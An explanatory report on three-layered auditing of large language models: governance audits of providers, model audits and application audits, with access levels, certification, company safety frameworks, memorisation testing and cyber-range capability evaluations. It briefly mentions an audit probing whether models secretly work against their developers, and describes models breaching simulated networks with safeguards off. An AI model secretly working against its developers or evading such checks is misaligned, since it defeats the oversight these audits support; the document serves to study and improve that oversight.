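# Three-layered AI auditing: linked audits of the developer, the model and the application

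## Where the three-layered proposal came from and the distinctions it uses

Three-layered auditing is a proposed procedure for checking large language models, the AI systems that generate text and code in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Independent auditors examine the company that trains a model, the model itself, and the products that other companies build on it. The auditors at each level use the findings from the others. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) proposed the procedure in *Auditing large language models*, shortly after ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in two months. Researchers, companies and policymakers were already calling for audits of such models, but Mökander and colleagues judged that nobody had yet worked out how to do them.

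### One model, many products

Earlier AI audits dealt mostly with systems that performed a single task. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021), for example, sets out a procedure for auditing hiring software. An auditor of such software knows from the start what it is for, whom it affects and which employment laws apply.

A large language model has no such fixed purpose. Its maker trains it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, which gives it a general command of language. Other organisations then adapt it, either by training it further on a small set of examples from their own field or by writing instructions for it. One model can end up inside a spell-checker, a translation service and a tool for diagnosing illness. An auditor of the model cannot examine products that do not exist yet, and an auditor of the diagnostic tool may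 be unable to see what text the model was trained on or how its maker tested it. If the tool harms a patient, it is unclear how much responsibility each organisation bears.

Large models also sometimes show abilities that smaller versions lacked and that their makers did not predict, which researchers call emergent capabilities. Some models go on learning from new data, so a test result can go out of date. (This does not happen once the maker has fixed the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

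Mökander and colleagues (2023) define an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering and judging evidence about an entity and reporting the result to the people concerned. The entity may be software, an organisation, a process or a combination of these, so one scheme can cover both a company and its model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses a similar definition but adds that auditors typically check against standards, regulations or ethical guidelines fixed in advance. The 2023 definition has no such condition, so it also covers investigations of harms that no standard yet describes. Certification is narrower because it requires a predefined standard and institutions that protect the integrity of the process.

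In what follows, the provider is the organisation that trains a general-purpose model and makes it available, and a downstream developer is an organisation that builds a product or service on a provider's model. The three layers are:

- A **governance audit** examines a provider's procedures, responsibilities, incentives and risk management.
- A **model audit** examines a trained model's capabilities and limitations before anyone puts it to a specific use.
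- An **application audit** examines a product built on a model: its purpose, its legality and its effects on people and the environment.

All three kinds of audit have precedents. Corporate IT auditors have long reviewed how companies develop software, computer scientists have long tested models, and product certifiers test consumer goods for safety before sale. Mökander and colleagues argue that language models need all three practices together.

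### The distinctions behind the design

The three-layered proposal draws on several distinctions from earlier writing on audits, including one between compliance audits and risk audits. A compliance audit checks something against an existing rule. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires independent audits of companies that use AI in employment decisions. A risk audit starts from an open question, such as how a new model might leak personal data, and looks for harms whether or not a rule mentions them. Mökander and colleagues gave two reasons why compliance audits could not be enough for language models: standards for them had yet to emerge, and a model used in many sectors does not fit any single sector's rules. The second reason still holds, but the first has weakened since the European Union's AI Act came into effect in August 2024. As Verma and colleagues note, the Act covers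 general-purpose models.

A provider's own staff carry out internal audits, for example when an audit team tests a model and reports to the board, while outsiders carry out external ones. ProPublica, a news organisation, did an external audit of COMPAS, software that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending, and found racial bias in it. Internal auditors see more, but they may collude with the people they are checking, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. External auditors are more credible but often struggle to get the information they need. ProPublica's audit was also adversarial, meaning that outsiders set out to expose harm without privileged access to the system. In a collaborative audit, the company gives the auditor access and helps look for problems. The three-layered proposal calls for audits that are both external and collaborative.

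The most important distinction for the layers is between governance audits and technology audits. When examining a model's training data, a governance auditor asks who approved the sources, under what procedure, and who answers for mistakes. A technology auditor tests the system itself, for instance by trying to make the model reproduce private details from that data. Earlier researchers had already divided technology audits into functionality audits, which examine the system's purpose, model audits, which examine how it reaches its outputs, and impact audits, which examine how those outputs affect people and the environment. Mökander and colleagues kept the model audit as a separate layer and combined functionality and impact audits in the application audit.

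The last two pairs concern time. Auditors can work before deployment, when they can still prevent harm, or after it, when they can see what happens. For example, an auditor can test a hiring product on invented applications before it goes on sale, or look at whom it has recommended once it is in use. Work after deployment can be a single check, known in the literature as a snapshot, or continuous. An annual test of whether the hiring product favours men is a snapshot, while a program that monitors its recommendations all year and raises an alarm when they drift outside a set range is continuous. Most AI audits in 2023 were snapshots, which suit a stable product better than one whose underlying model may change or turn out to have unexpected abilities.

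### How much an auditor may see

An external auditor depends on what the company will disclose, so the proposal has to specify access for each layer. Mökander and colleagues used a typology for this that Adriano Koshiyama, Emre Kazim and Philip Treleaven published in 2022. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) describes seven levels of access. From level 2 upwards, each level adds to the one below. In the paper's notation, *f* is the model, *x* the inputs in its training data, *y* the recorded outcomes for those inputs, *θ* the model's parameters and *L* the objective that the developer trained it to meet.

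| Level | What the auditor has | Example of what the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | No access to the model, only to the process of developing it | Work through a checklist |
| 2. Model access ("black-box") | The ability to query *f* with invented inputs | Search for inputs that make the model fail |
| 3. Input access | The training inputs, *x* | Compare how often the model favours each group |
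| 4. Outcome access | The recorded outcomes, *y* | Compare how often the model is wrong about each group |
| 5. Parameter control | The ability to change *θ* | Test whether results stay stable under small changes |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective, *L* | Retrain the model and measure what fairness costs in accuracy |
| 7. "White-box" | The model's architecture and all remaining details | Review how the developer selected and validated the model |

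As the access level rises, the auditor's findings become more detailed and the company reveals more. For example, if a model scores job applicants, an auditor with level 3 access can compute *f(x)* for everyone in the training data and find that the model recommends fewer women than men. The auditor needs level 4 to compare *f(x)* with *y* and find out whether the model rejects women who would have done the job well more often than it rejects equally capable men. At level 6 the auditor can work with *L(f_θ(x), y)*, the quantity that training was meant to improve, and see how the model would behave under different settings.

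Mökander and colleagues reduce the seven levels of access to three bands. Governance auditors need the highest access, model auditors need a middle level that lets them manipulate parameters and review the training objective, and application auditors usually need only low access. The highest band matches level 7 of the original typology only loosely. Koshiyama and colleagues consider level 7 more appropriate for internal auditors or in-house consultants, because it may require agreements on confidentiality, intellectual property and data sharing. The 2023 proposal gives this access to outsiders and accepts such agreements as an extra burden. Their level 7 also mainly covers a model and its data, whereas a governance auditor needs to enter offices, read internal documents and interview staff.

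The three-layered proposal uses "white-box" to mean full access to everything. *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for access to a model's inner workings. It uses "outside-the-box" for access to information about the model's training and deployment, such as documentation, code, data and the company's own test results. This later division better describes governance audits, which depend mainly on outside-the-box access.

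### Seven claims and three layers

From these distinctions Mökander and colleagues derive seven claims about how audits of language models should work. Each has a counterpart in the design:

1. Procedures that check compliance alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance. The proposal combines open-ended risk audits, mainly of the provider and the model, with compliance checks on applications.
2. External audits are necessary. Independent third parties carry out the audits at all three layers.
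3. Providers and auditors must actively collaborate. Providers supply access and expertise throughout.
4. Procedures must include both governance and technology audits. The governance audit covers the organisation, while the model and application audits cover the technology.
5. Technology audits need significant changes in method before they can deal with language models. A model auditor may, for example, test a model on many possible uses and combine the results.
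6. Model audits will play a key role in identifying a model's limitations and telling others about them. They therefore form a separate layer.
7. Procedures must include some continuous auditing after deployment. This takes place at the application layer.

Mökander and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of audits that would satisfy the claims, because overlapping audits blur responsibilities and use up scarce resources. The number three comes largely from claims 4, 6 and 7. A scheme that must examine both an organisation and a technology needs more than one audit. Because a provider knows little about how others will use its model, part of the technical work has to examine the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Continuous monitoring has to take place in the products, where outputs reach people. The audits therefore have to cover a company, a model and a product. The other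 four claims mostly govern how auditors should carry out this work.

This derivation is reasonable, but it does not prove that three is the minimum. Mökander and colleagues say that there are many ways to satisfy the claims and that the boundaries between the audits overlap. A review of training data, for example, could belong to the governance audit or the model audit. They also considered adding governance audits of downstream developers, but left them out because so many scattered companies build on language models that these audits would be difficult to carry out. They wanted the chosen audits together to be enough to identify the risks of language models, but later in the article they accept that some harms fall outside the scheme, such as the loss of work for translators and copywriters.

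### How the proposal was made, and what has followed

Mökander and colleagues developed the proposal in five steps. First, they reviewed 126 documents, which they found by searching five academic databases and following citations to procedures from companies, governments and industry associations. Second, they sorted the procedures in those documents by type, which gave them most of the distinctions above. Third, they compared the strengths of existing audits with the problems that language models pose, and based their claims on the gaps. Their appendix mentions six claims, although the main text defends seven. Fourth, they drafted the smallest set of audits that met the claims. Finally, they refined the draft through more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, policymakers and developers at leading AI companies.

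They state that these five steps were all the research in the study, and none was a trial audit of a real system. The interviews are some evidence that people who know the field found the scheme sensible, but they cannot show how many problems the three audits would find, what the audits would cost, or whether auditors would actually pass their findings to one another. Mökander and colleagues are fairly open about this kind of limit, and describe designing such procedures as "an art, not a science".

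Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) presented a second version of the proposal in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, a preprint based on the 2023 article. They extend the scheme from language models to generative AI in general, including systems that produce images and audio. They keep the three layers and most of the distinctions but drop the numbered claims. They are also more cautious, describing how audits could work if policymakers and providers want them, without making the case for audits. The chapter appeared under the same title in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2025).

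As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to run all three audits on one system. Researchers have built some individual pieces. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents working software that records events from a model's fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring in a log designed to reveal tampering. Such records could help auditors at more than one layer, but the paper leaves to future research how auditors would use them and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour. Other researchers have proposed layered schemes. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) sets out four layers for medical AI and, like the 2023 proposal, bases its recommended procedure on existing literature.

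Outside audits of the leading providers are also at an early stage. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in four organisations to assess its work from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, was to investigate whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, then complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Even on OpenAI's account, the programme is far from an audit of a provider, its model and the products built on it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

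## Governance audits: examining the organisation that builds the model

In a governance audit, the auditor looks at how a provider makes decisions about its models. Mökander and colleagues include this layer because a company's procedures and incentives shape the technology it builds, and because the provider can manage some of the risks better than anyone else. They add that safety measures work best when a company applies them openly and consistently, with support from its executives.

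In a governance audit, the auditor reviews the provider's governance structures and quality management, creates a dated record of how the provider developed the model, and maps who is responsible for what. These three tasks are a minimum, and auditors may add others for particular sectors or countries.

The 2023 article only outlines the three tasks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the evidence an auditor would collect and how to test it. It covers internal auditors, who report to the company's board, whereas Mökander and colleagues want outsiders to do the audits, but the evidence is much the same in both cases. The tests in the 2025 paper are illustrations, not results from audits of real AI companies.

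Gomez and colleagues have the auditor check both the design and the operation of each control (a measure the company relies on to manage a risk). Suppose a company requires its safety team to approve every release. The control is well designed if the team sees the test results and can refuse approval. It operates effectively if the company releases no model without the team's approval.

### Reviewing governance structures and quality management

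The auditor asks for organisation charts, safety policies, minutes of the board and its risk committee, and any statement of how much risk the company will accept. The auditor also interviews staff and reviews recent decisions with the people who made them. According to Gomez and colleagues, the aim is to check that the right people make the right decisions with the right information.

Quality management means the routines a company uses to check its own work. The auditor has to judge whether these routines can catch problems specific to language models. For example, a routine written for ordinary software might confirm that each function returns the expected answer but include no step for dealing with a model's unplanned abilities.

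Gomez and colleagues suggest several tests that would expose failings:

- The auditor looks for a documented case in which the company's safety framework stopped or changed a release. If there is none, perhaps no model ever came near the limits, or perhaps nobody treats the framework as binding. The auditor then has to find out which.
- The auditor reads the unredacted minutes for any release that went ahead while someone's recorded safety concern was still unresolved.
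- The auditor compares actual releases with the company's stated limits, such as zero tolerance for models that help people make biological weapons.

Mökander and colleagues warn that confirmation bias may stop a provider's own quality experts from seeing critical flaws. Outside auditors rely on staff to tell them where to look, and staff are unlikely to do so if they expect punishment. Mökander and colleagues therefore ask auditors to keep accountability separate from blame at this stage. For example, an auditor might record that nobody reviewed a set of test results, and whose job it was, without treating this as misconduct.

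### Creating a dated record of development

The second task produces an audit trail. It covers the model's intended purpose, its design specifications, the developers' main choices, the training data and the tests. Providers can record much of this in standard documents. A datasheet describes a dataset, a model card describes a trained model and its intended uses, and a system card describes the larger system around the model. Mökander and colleagues cite Meta's detailed notes on training its OPT language model as a good example.

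The dates matter because a purpose written in advance gives auditors something to check the finished model against. If the provider writes the purpose afterwards, it can simply describe whatever the model turned out to do. The provider can also copy the list of intended uses into its licences to prohibit downstream developers from using the model for anything else.

Mökander and colleagues also expect that having to justify choices in writing will make developers think harder about them. For example, a developer can train a model with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much the model memorises about any one person. This generally makes the model less accurate and slower to train. The developer should record how it weighed these drawbacks against the gain in privacy, and why it decided as it did.

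An auditor cannot rely on summary documents alone. Gomez and colleagues list the underlying records: logs of where training data came from and what the filters removed, the version history of the training code, and saved copies of the model from different points in training. Failings would include a code change that nobody authorised or documented, or a mismatch between the model the safety team tested and the model the company released. The auditor can check for a mismatch by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two model files, since the fingerprints will differ if anyone altered the model between testing and release.

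A company also has to keep the trail long enough for it to be useful. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company's routine deletion schedule erases the conversations around a safety incident before investigators can examine them. The company then cannot establish the cause, and the incident is more likely to happen again.

### Mapping who is responsible for what

The auditor also works out who decides, who advises and who checks at each stage of development. The evidence includes job descriptions, the written powers of committees, and the procedure for raising concerns with senior managers. The auditor interviews the people named in these documents to find out whether they know their duties. A typical failing would be a risk that each of two teams thinks the other is handling, or a manager who approves their own work.

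Mökander and colleagues argue that a provider cannot pass all responsibility to the companies that adapt its model, because some harms are reasonably foreseeable. They cite a study which found that commercial software for classifying people's gender from photographs was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. After the researchers published their results, all the providers quickly made their products more accurate. Mökander and colleagues conclude that the main problem was poor risk management.

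The quick repairs suggest that the companies could have fixed the problem earlier. They don't show whether anyone there had the job of looking for it, or whether someone had found it and been ignored. An auditor with a map of responsibilities could find out.

### Why the auditor needs deep access, and who sees the report

Mökander and colleagues ask for the highest access level here because the auditor has to understand how and why the provider developed the model. Besides the offices, documents and staff, the auditor needs access to the training data, methods and objectives. Auditors of corporate IT already have full access to reports on a company's operations. Mökander and colleagues also argue for this access on safety grounds, because a provider may have high-risk projects that it prefers not to discuss in public, and the auditor should check the safeguards on those too.

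Gomez and colleagues divide the information an auditor might need into four types, using a classification from earlier work on outside reviews of AI companies:

| Type | Examples | What the auditor can judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is supposed to make each decision |
| Procedural | Working procedures, system documentation, testing methods | Whether the controls are well designed |
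| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model parameters, system logs, test results | Whether the technical safeguards work |

A company can easily leave out operational information by handing over only its written procedures. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Boeing had documented procedures, but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them, a failure that contributed to fatal accidents.

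They consider technical information less critical for a governance audit than the other three types. If they are right, Mökander and colleagues may be asking for more than a governance auditor needs. This matters to providers because technical information is the most dangerous to share. Someone who stole a model's parameters could use the model without the provider's restrictions. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different auditors different access. Generalists would read policies and governance documents on the company's normal systems, while technical specialists would examine sensitive material in a "clean room", a closed computer environment from which they cannot export data. An auditor who still lacks important evidence should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance", and explain what was missing.

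The full report goes to the provider's managers and directors. Mökander and colleagues want it to list every weakness plainly. The auditor may recommend changes, but the provider decides whether to make them. Such reports usually stay private, but the auditor can prepare some of the evidence for others. Regulators may receive evidence that the provider meets a legal requirement, such as having a risk management system. Downstream developers receive information on the model's intended purpose, how the provider tested it, and its known risks and limitations.

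This arrangement weakens one of the article's own arguments for governance audits, that publishing the results stops companies from covering up bad outcomes. Directors can ignore a private report. If the provider has a say in what regulators and customers see, it can also leave out the most embarrassing weaknesses. But staff would probably be less frank with an auditor who published everything.

### What a governance audit can catch

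Suppose a company requires its safety committee to approve every new model, and an executive releases one before the committee has met. The model may pass every test, because it behaves the same with or without approval. The evidence is in the company's records, where the approval is missing or dated after the release. The breach matters even if this model is harmless, because the same executive could later release a harmful one without approval. Gomez and colleagues give a release without the required safety sign-off as an example of an event that should trigger an unscheduled audit.

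Testers also cannot tell from a model how well its developer controls who may use a dangerous capability. They can establish that the model is good at breaking into computer networks, but not which employees can use it before release or how the company vets customers who ask for special access. A governance auditor can examine the access lists, the vetting procedure and the licence terms, and might find that former employees still have working accounts or that sales staff approve customers whom nobody has vetted.

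Mökander and colleagues therefore count malicious use among the risks that governance audits address directly. They also count leaks of private information, because the auditor can review where the training data came from and whether the provider used methods that protect privacy.

Gomez and colleagues place access controls, monitoring and incident response in a separate "system-level" audit, which uses methods from IT and cybersecurity. The three-layered proposal has no such level, so much of this work would fall to the governance auditor, who would need to understand computer security as well as boards and committees.

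### What a governance audit misses

Good governance on paper can hide technical failures. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents. Investigators found that it had still left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have concluded that the company was managing its risks well.

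The Equifax case best supports the argument against audits that stop at documents. An auditor with the access that Mökander and colleagues propose could have asked for the patching records and compared them with the list of known flaws. But the auditor would need to know which technical records to ask for, and some failures leave no such record. If a provider has installed a filter to block requests for help with weapons, a governance auditor can confirm that someone approved it and someone monitors it, but somebody has to attack the filter to find out how often people get past it.

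For most other risks, a governance audit helps only indirectly. Mökander and colleagues say that model and application audits better address discrimination, misinformation and users' overconfidence in human-like systems. A provider can follow a careful procedure for reducing bias and still end up with a biased model. For these risks, the governance auditor mainly makes sure that the provider tells others about the model's limitations and intended purpose.

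### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can already pay outsiders to audit how they govern AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that certification to the standard is voluntary and that accredited bodies carry it out. A certificate typically lasts three years, and the certifier returns each year for a smaller "surveillance" audit.

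The certifier checks the organisation against requirements on leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An annex provides a reference set of controls. The organisation must assess its risks and the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals or society. The certifier records any requirement the organisation fails to meet.

The certifier's work overlaps with a governance auditor's, especially in reviewing management structures, but the certifier examines the organisation's processes and does not evaluate its AI systems. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a way to add technical assessments to these audits for systems such as robotaxis, notes that a certificate does not establish that a deployed system is safe or secure. Under the standard, which risks are unacceptable also depends on contracts, laws and the organisation's circumstances.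 Two providers could therefore both hold certificates while disagreeing about which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, obtained its certificate in January 2025 and called it independent validation that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks (Anthropic, 2025). That claim is about the company's processes, which the certifier examined, and gives no information about how any version of Claude behaves.

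In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). It covers the expertise auditors need, conflicts of interest, how long an audit should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. Certification of an AI product remains a separate process, although product certifiers can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work.

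### What companies promise about audits

After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

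Two of the criteria concern audits. The internal audit criterion covers independent checks by the company's own auditors, and the external one covers audits and reviews by third parties. These are the scores for eight of the companies:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | What the company says about external audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% | Annual audits of compliance with the framework, plus expert advice |
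| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | A review about once a year, limited to procedure |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | Outside security tests and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | No concrete commitment |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
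| xAI | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |

Amazon, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA also scored 0% on internal audit, bringing the number of companies with that score to seven. Even Microsoft's 50% is based on a statement that its framework is subject to the company's general internal audit process. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would assess AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

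The two highest scores for external audit, G42's and Anthropic's, need some caution. Stelling and most of the other researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to write G42's framework, as they disclose. Anthropic's score applies to the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Both companies also promised mainly to let outsiders check compliance. A reviewer doing this could discover a missing sign-off, but would not have to judge whether the approved safeguards were any good.

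The rest of the risk governance scores show a similar imbalance. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Far fewer described anyone whose job was to challenge those decisions. Eight scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and only G42 described a formal risk committee at management level. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

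Companies could do better by copying commitments their competitors have already made. The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 75%.

These scores measure what companies have written down. A company with good internal auditors may not mention them in its framework, and another may make promises that it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders could spot this because the results should have been public. But if a company skips an internal review it promised, an auditor needs access to its records and staff to find out.

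## Model audits: examining the trained model before it is put to use

A governance auditor can establish that a provider's safety committee approved a model's release, and a model auditor tests the model to find out whether the committee had good reason to.

According to Mökander and colleagues, a model audit should help the provider improve the model and tell outsiders what the model can and cannot do. If an auditor finds that a model repeats personal details from its training data, the provider can retrain it, rule out sensitive uses in its licences or limit who gets access. A company planning a medical assistant, for example, needs to know before it starts if the model often gets drug doses wrong. The auditor can use the same tests for both purposes but has to report the results differently, because the provider's engineers need to know what causes a weakness, while the medical company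 mainly needs to know how to work around it.

Mökander and colleagues would make this audit compulsory for every provider. The auditor would have a middle level of access, which includes the training data but not the company's internal procedures.

### Two ways to examine a model with no fixed use

One method is to inspect properties that stay the same however the model is used. An auditor can check whether the training data is complete and consistent without knowing who will use the model. For example, the auditor might find very little Swahili text in the data, which suggests that the model will work badly for Swahili speakers.

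This kind of inspection is expensive because the datasets are so large, although software can do part of it. The results can also be misleading. Mökander and colleagues note that biased text in the training data sometimes helps a model recognise bias, which the provider can later train it to avoid. An auditor who finds offensive text in the data therefore still has to check what the model does.

The other method is to test the model on many possible uses and combine the results. Mökander and colleagues think this will often be more useful for judging performance, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give each use. Suppose a model answers 95% of customer-service questions correctly but only 55% of medical ones. If the auditor expects nine customer-service questions for every medical one and weights the results accordingly, the model scores 91%. If the auditor gives the two subjects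 equal weight because medical mistakes do more harm, the model scores 75%. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that saw only the first could badly misjudge the model. The auditor should therefore publish the separate results and the weights with any overall score.

### Choosing what to test

An auditor cannot test everything, so Mökander and colleagues suggest choosing properties that meet three criteria:

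- The property is socially and ethically relevant, meaning that it has a direct link to a known risk of language models.
- It is predictably transferable, meaning that it affects the products people build on the model.
- It is measurable with the tools and methods that auditors already have.

The third criterion excludes a lot. Discrimination, for example, is clearly relevant because a biased model can produce a biased product, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the situation and the country. A model auditor can find some of the causes, such as training data that reflects past injustice, but someone else has to judge the harm in a particular product.

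Mökander and colleagues give four examples of properties that do meet the criteria, and say that auditors can change the list:

| Property | What the auditor asks | Example of a test from the 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well does the model do various tasks? | BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tasks |
| Robustness | How does it cope with unusual or hostile inputs? | AdvGLUE, which measures how easily attacks cause mistakes |
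| Information security | How hard is it to extract the training data? | Exposure, a measure of memorised secrets |
| Truthfulness | How often does it produce falsehoods, and how bad are the worst ones? | TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on 38 subjects |

Most of these benchmarks are now outdated. The 2023 article already described the problem with an older one, GLUE, which combined results from several language tasks into a single score. Models soon matched non-expert humans on it, after which it could hardly distinguish good models from better ones. Exposure has remained useful for longer, and its exact definition makes it a good example of what an auditor can learn from a measurement.

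### Exposure: measuring what a model has memorised

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small language model on financial news to which they had added one sentence containing a social security number. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. The model was much smaller than its training data, so it could not have stored everything it was trained on.

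To measure this kind of memorisation, they plant a random secret in the training data, which they call a canary. It might be "The code is 402917", where any six-digit number was equally likely. After training, the tester calculates how probable the model makes this sentence and every other sentence of the same form. The tester then ranks all the possible codes from most to least probable. The exposure of the canary is:

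exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With six digits there are a million possible codes, which gives these results:

| Rank of the true code | Exposure | What it means for someone trying to guess the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits | The first guess is right |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | The thousandth guess is right |
| 500,000 | 1 bit | The model gives no help on average |
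| 1,000,000 | 0 bits | The true code is the last guess |

The formula comes from comparing how many guesses a person needs to find the code with and without the model. Without the model, the person needs about 500,000 guesses on average. With it, the person can try the codes in order of probability and needs as many guesses as the code's rank. Exposure is the logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second, plus one bit that Carlini and colleagues added to simplify the formula. A useless model therefore gives an exposure of 1 rather than 0.

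The maximum exposure depends on how many secrets are possible. A perfectly memorised four-digit PIN has an exposure of 13.3 bits, compared with 29.9 for a nine-digit number. This makes some sense, since anyone could guess the PIN fairly quickly without a model. But an auditor can compare two models by their exposure only if the canaries had the same form.

Carlini and colleagues used the method on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which Google trained on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that appeared only once showed no sign of memorisation. Even one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which puts it roughly in the most probable thousandth of possible phrases. By contrast, a small translation model had completely memorised a canary after four appearances.

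Carlini and colleagues also trained two models to almost the same accuracy with different training settings, and found that one memorised far more than the other. An auditor who tested only performance would have rated them equally, which is a good reason to treat information security as a separate property.

Someone has to plant the canaries before training, which is awkward for outside auditors. An auditor who arrives afterwards has to rely on canaries that the provider planted or train a second model in the same way, which would be extremely expensive for a large model. The auditor and the provider therefore need to agree on the test before the model exists. Exposure also doesn't measure a model's ability to infer private facts from a conversation without having memorised them. Mökander and colleagues leave such inferences to application audits.

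Researchers still use the measure. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) draws on it to audit memorisation in models that predict where people will travel.

### What model audits test now

Many of the most prominent model tests now look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks. This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when Mökander and colleagues expected governance audits to deal with most malicious use. But hacking ability meets their criteria for a model audit because it is clearly dangerous, many products built on the model could inherit it, and testers have found ways to measure it.

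The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, including their capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It has moved from short puzzles to long tasks. The institute points out that a hacking puzzle usually tests one skill, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps on several machines. Its testers therefore build "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to work through alone. An early range called The Last Ones had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts.

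Testers can also measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. The institute estimates how long human experts need for cybersecurity tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An auditor's description of a model's limits may therefore be out of date within months.

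In December 2026 the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026). The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders did not deliberately leave a weak route for models to find, although they had done so in earlier ranges.

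OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had not previously seen models in its ranges form and test their own hypotheses about a network, or build the tools they needed.

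These results support a judgement OpenAI had already made. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence about the second ability.

An auditor needs different tests for evidence about the first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group, Elite. A model that always beats the institute's hardest range can therefore still fail at a related skill, which supports the 2023 article's advice to use many tests.

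Model audits can also give reassuring results. NIST, the US standards agency, published an evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one set of 41 tests, Kimi K3 never developed an attack that took full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so in about 20.

### What a test of the model says about a product

The institute tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off to measure what the models could do, and it states that the results do not describe the public versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the test version had, and also offers a more permissive version to a smaller group of approved security professionals. One set of test results therefore applies to two products with quite different risks, since the public version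 might refuse requests that the more permissive version would help with.

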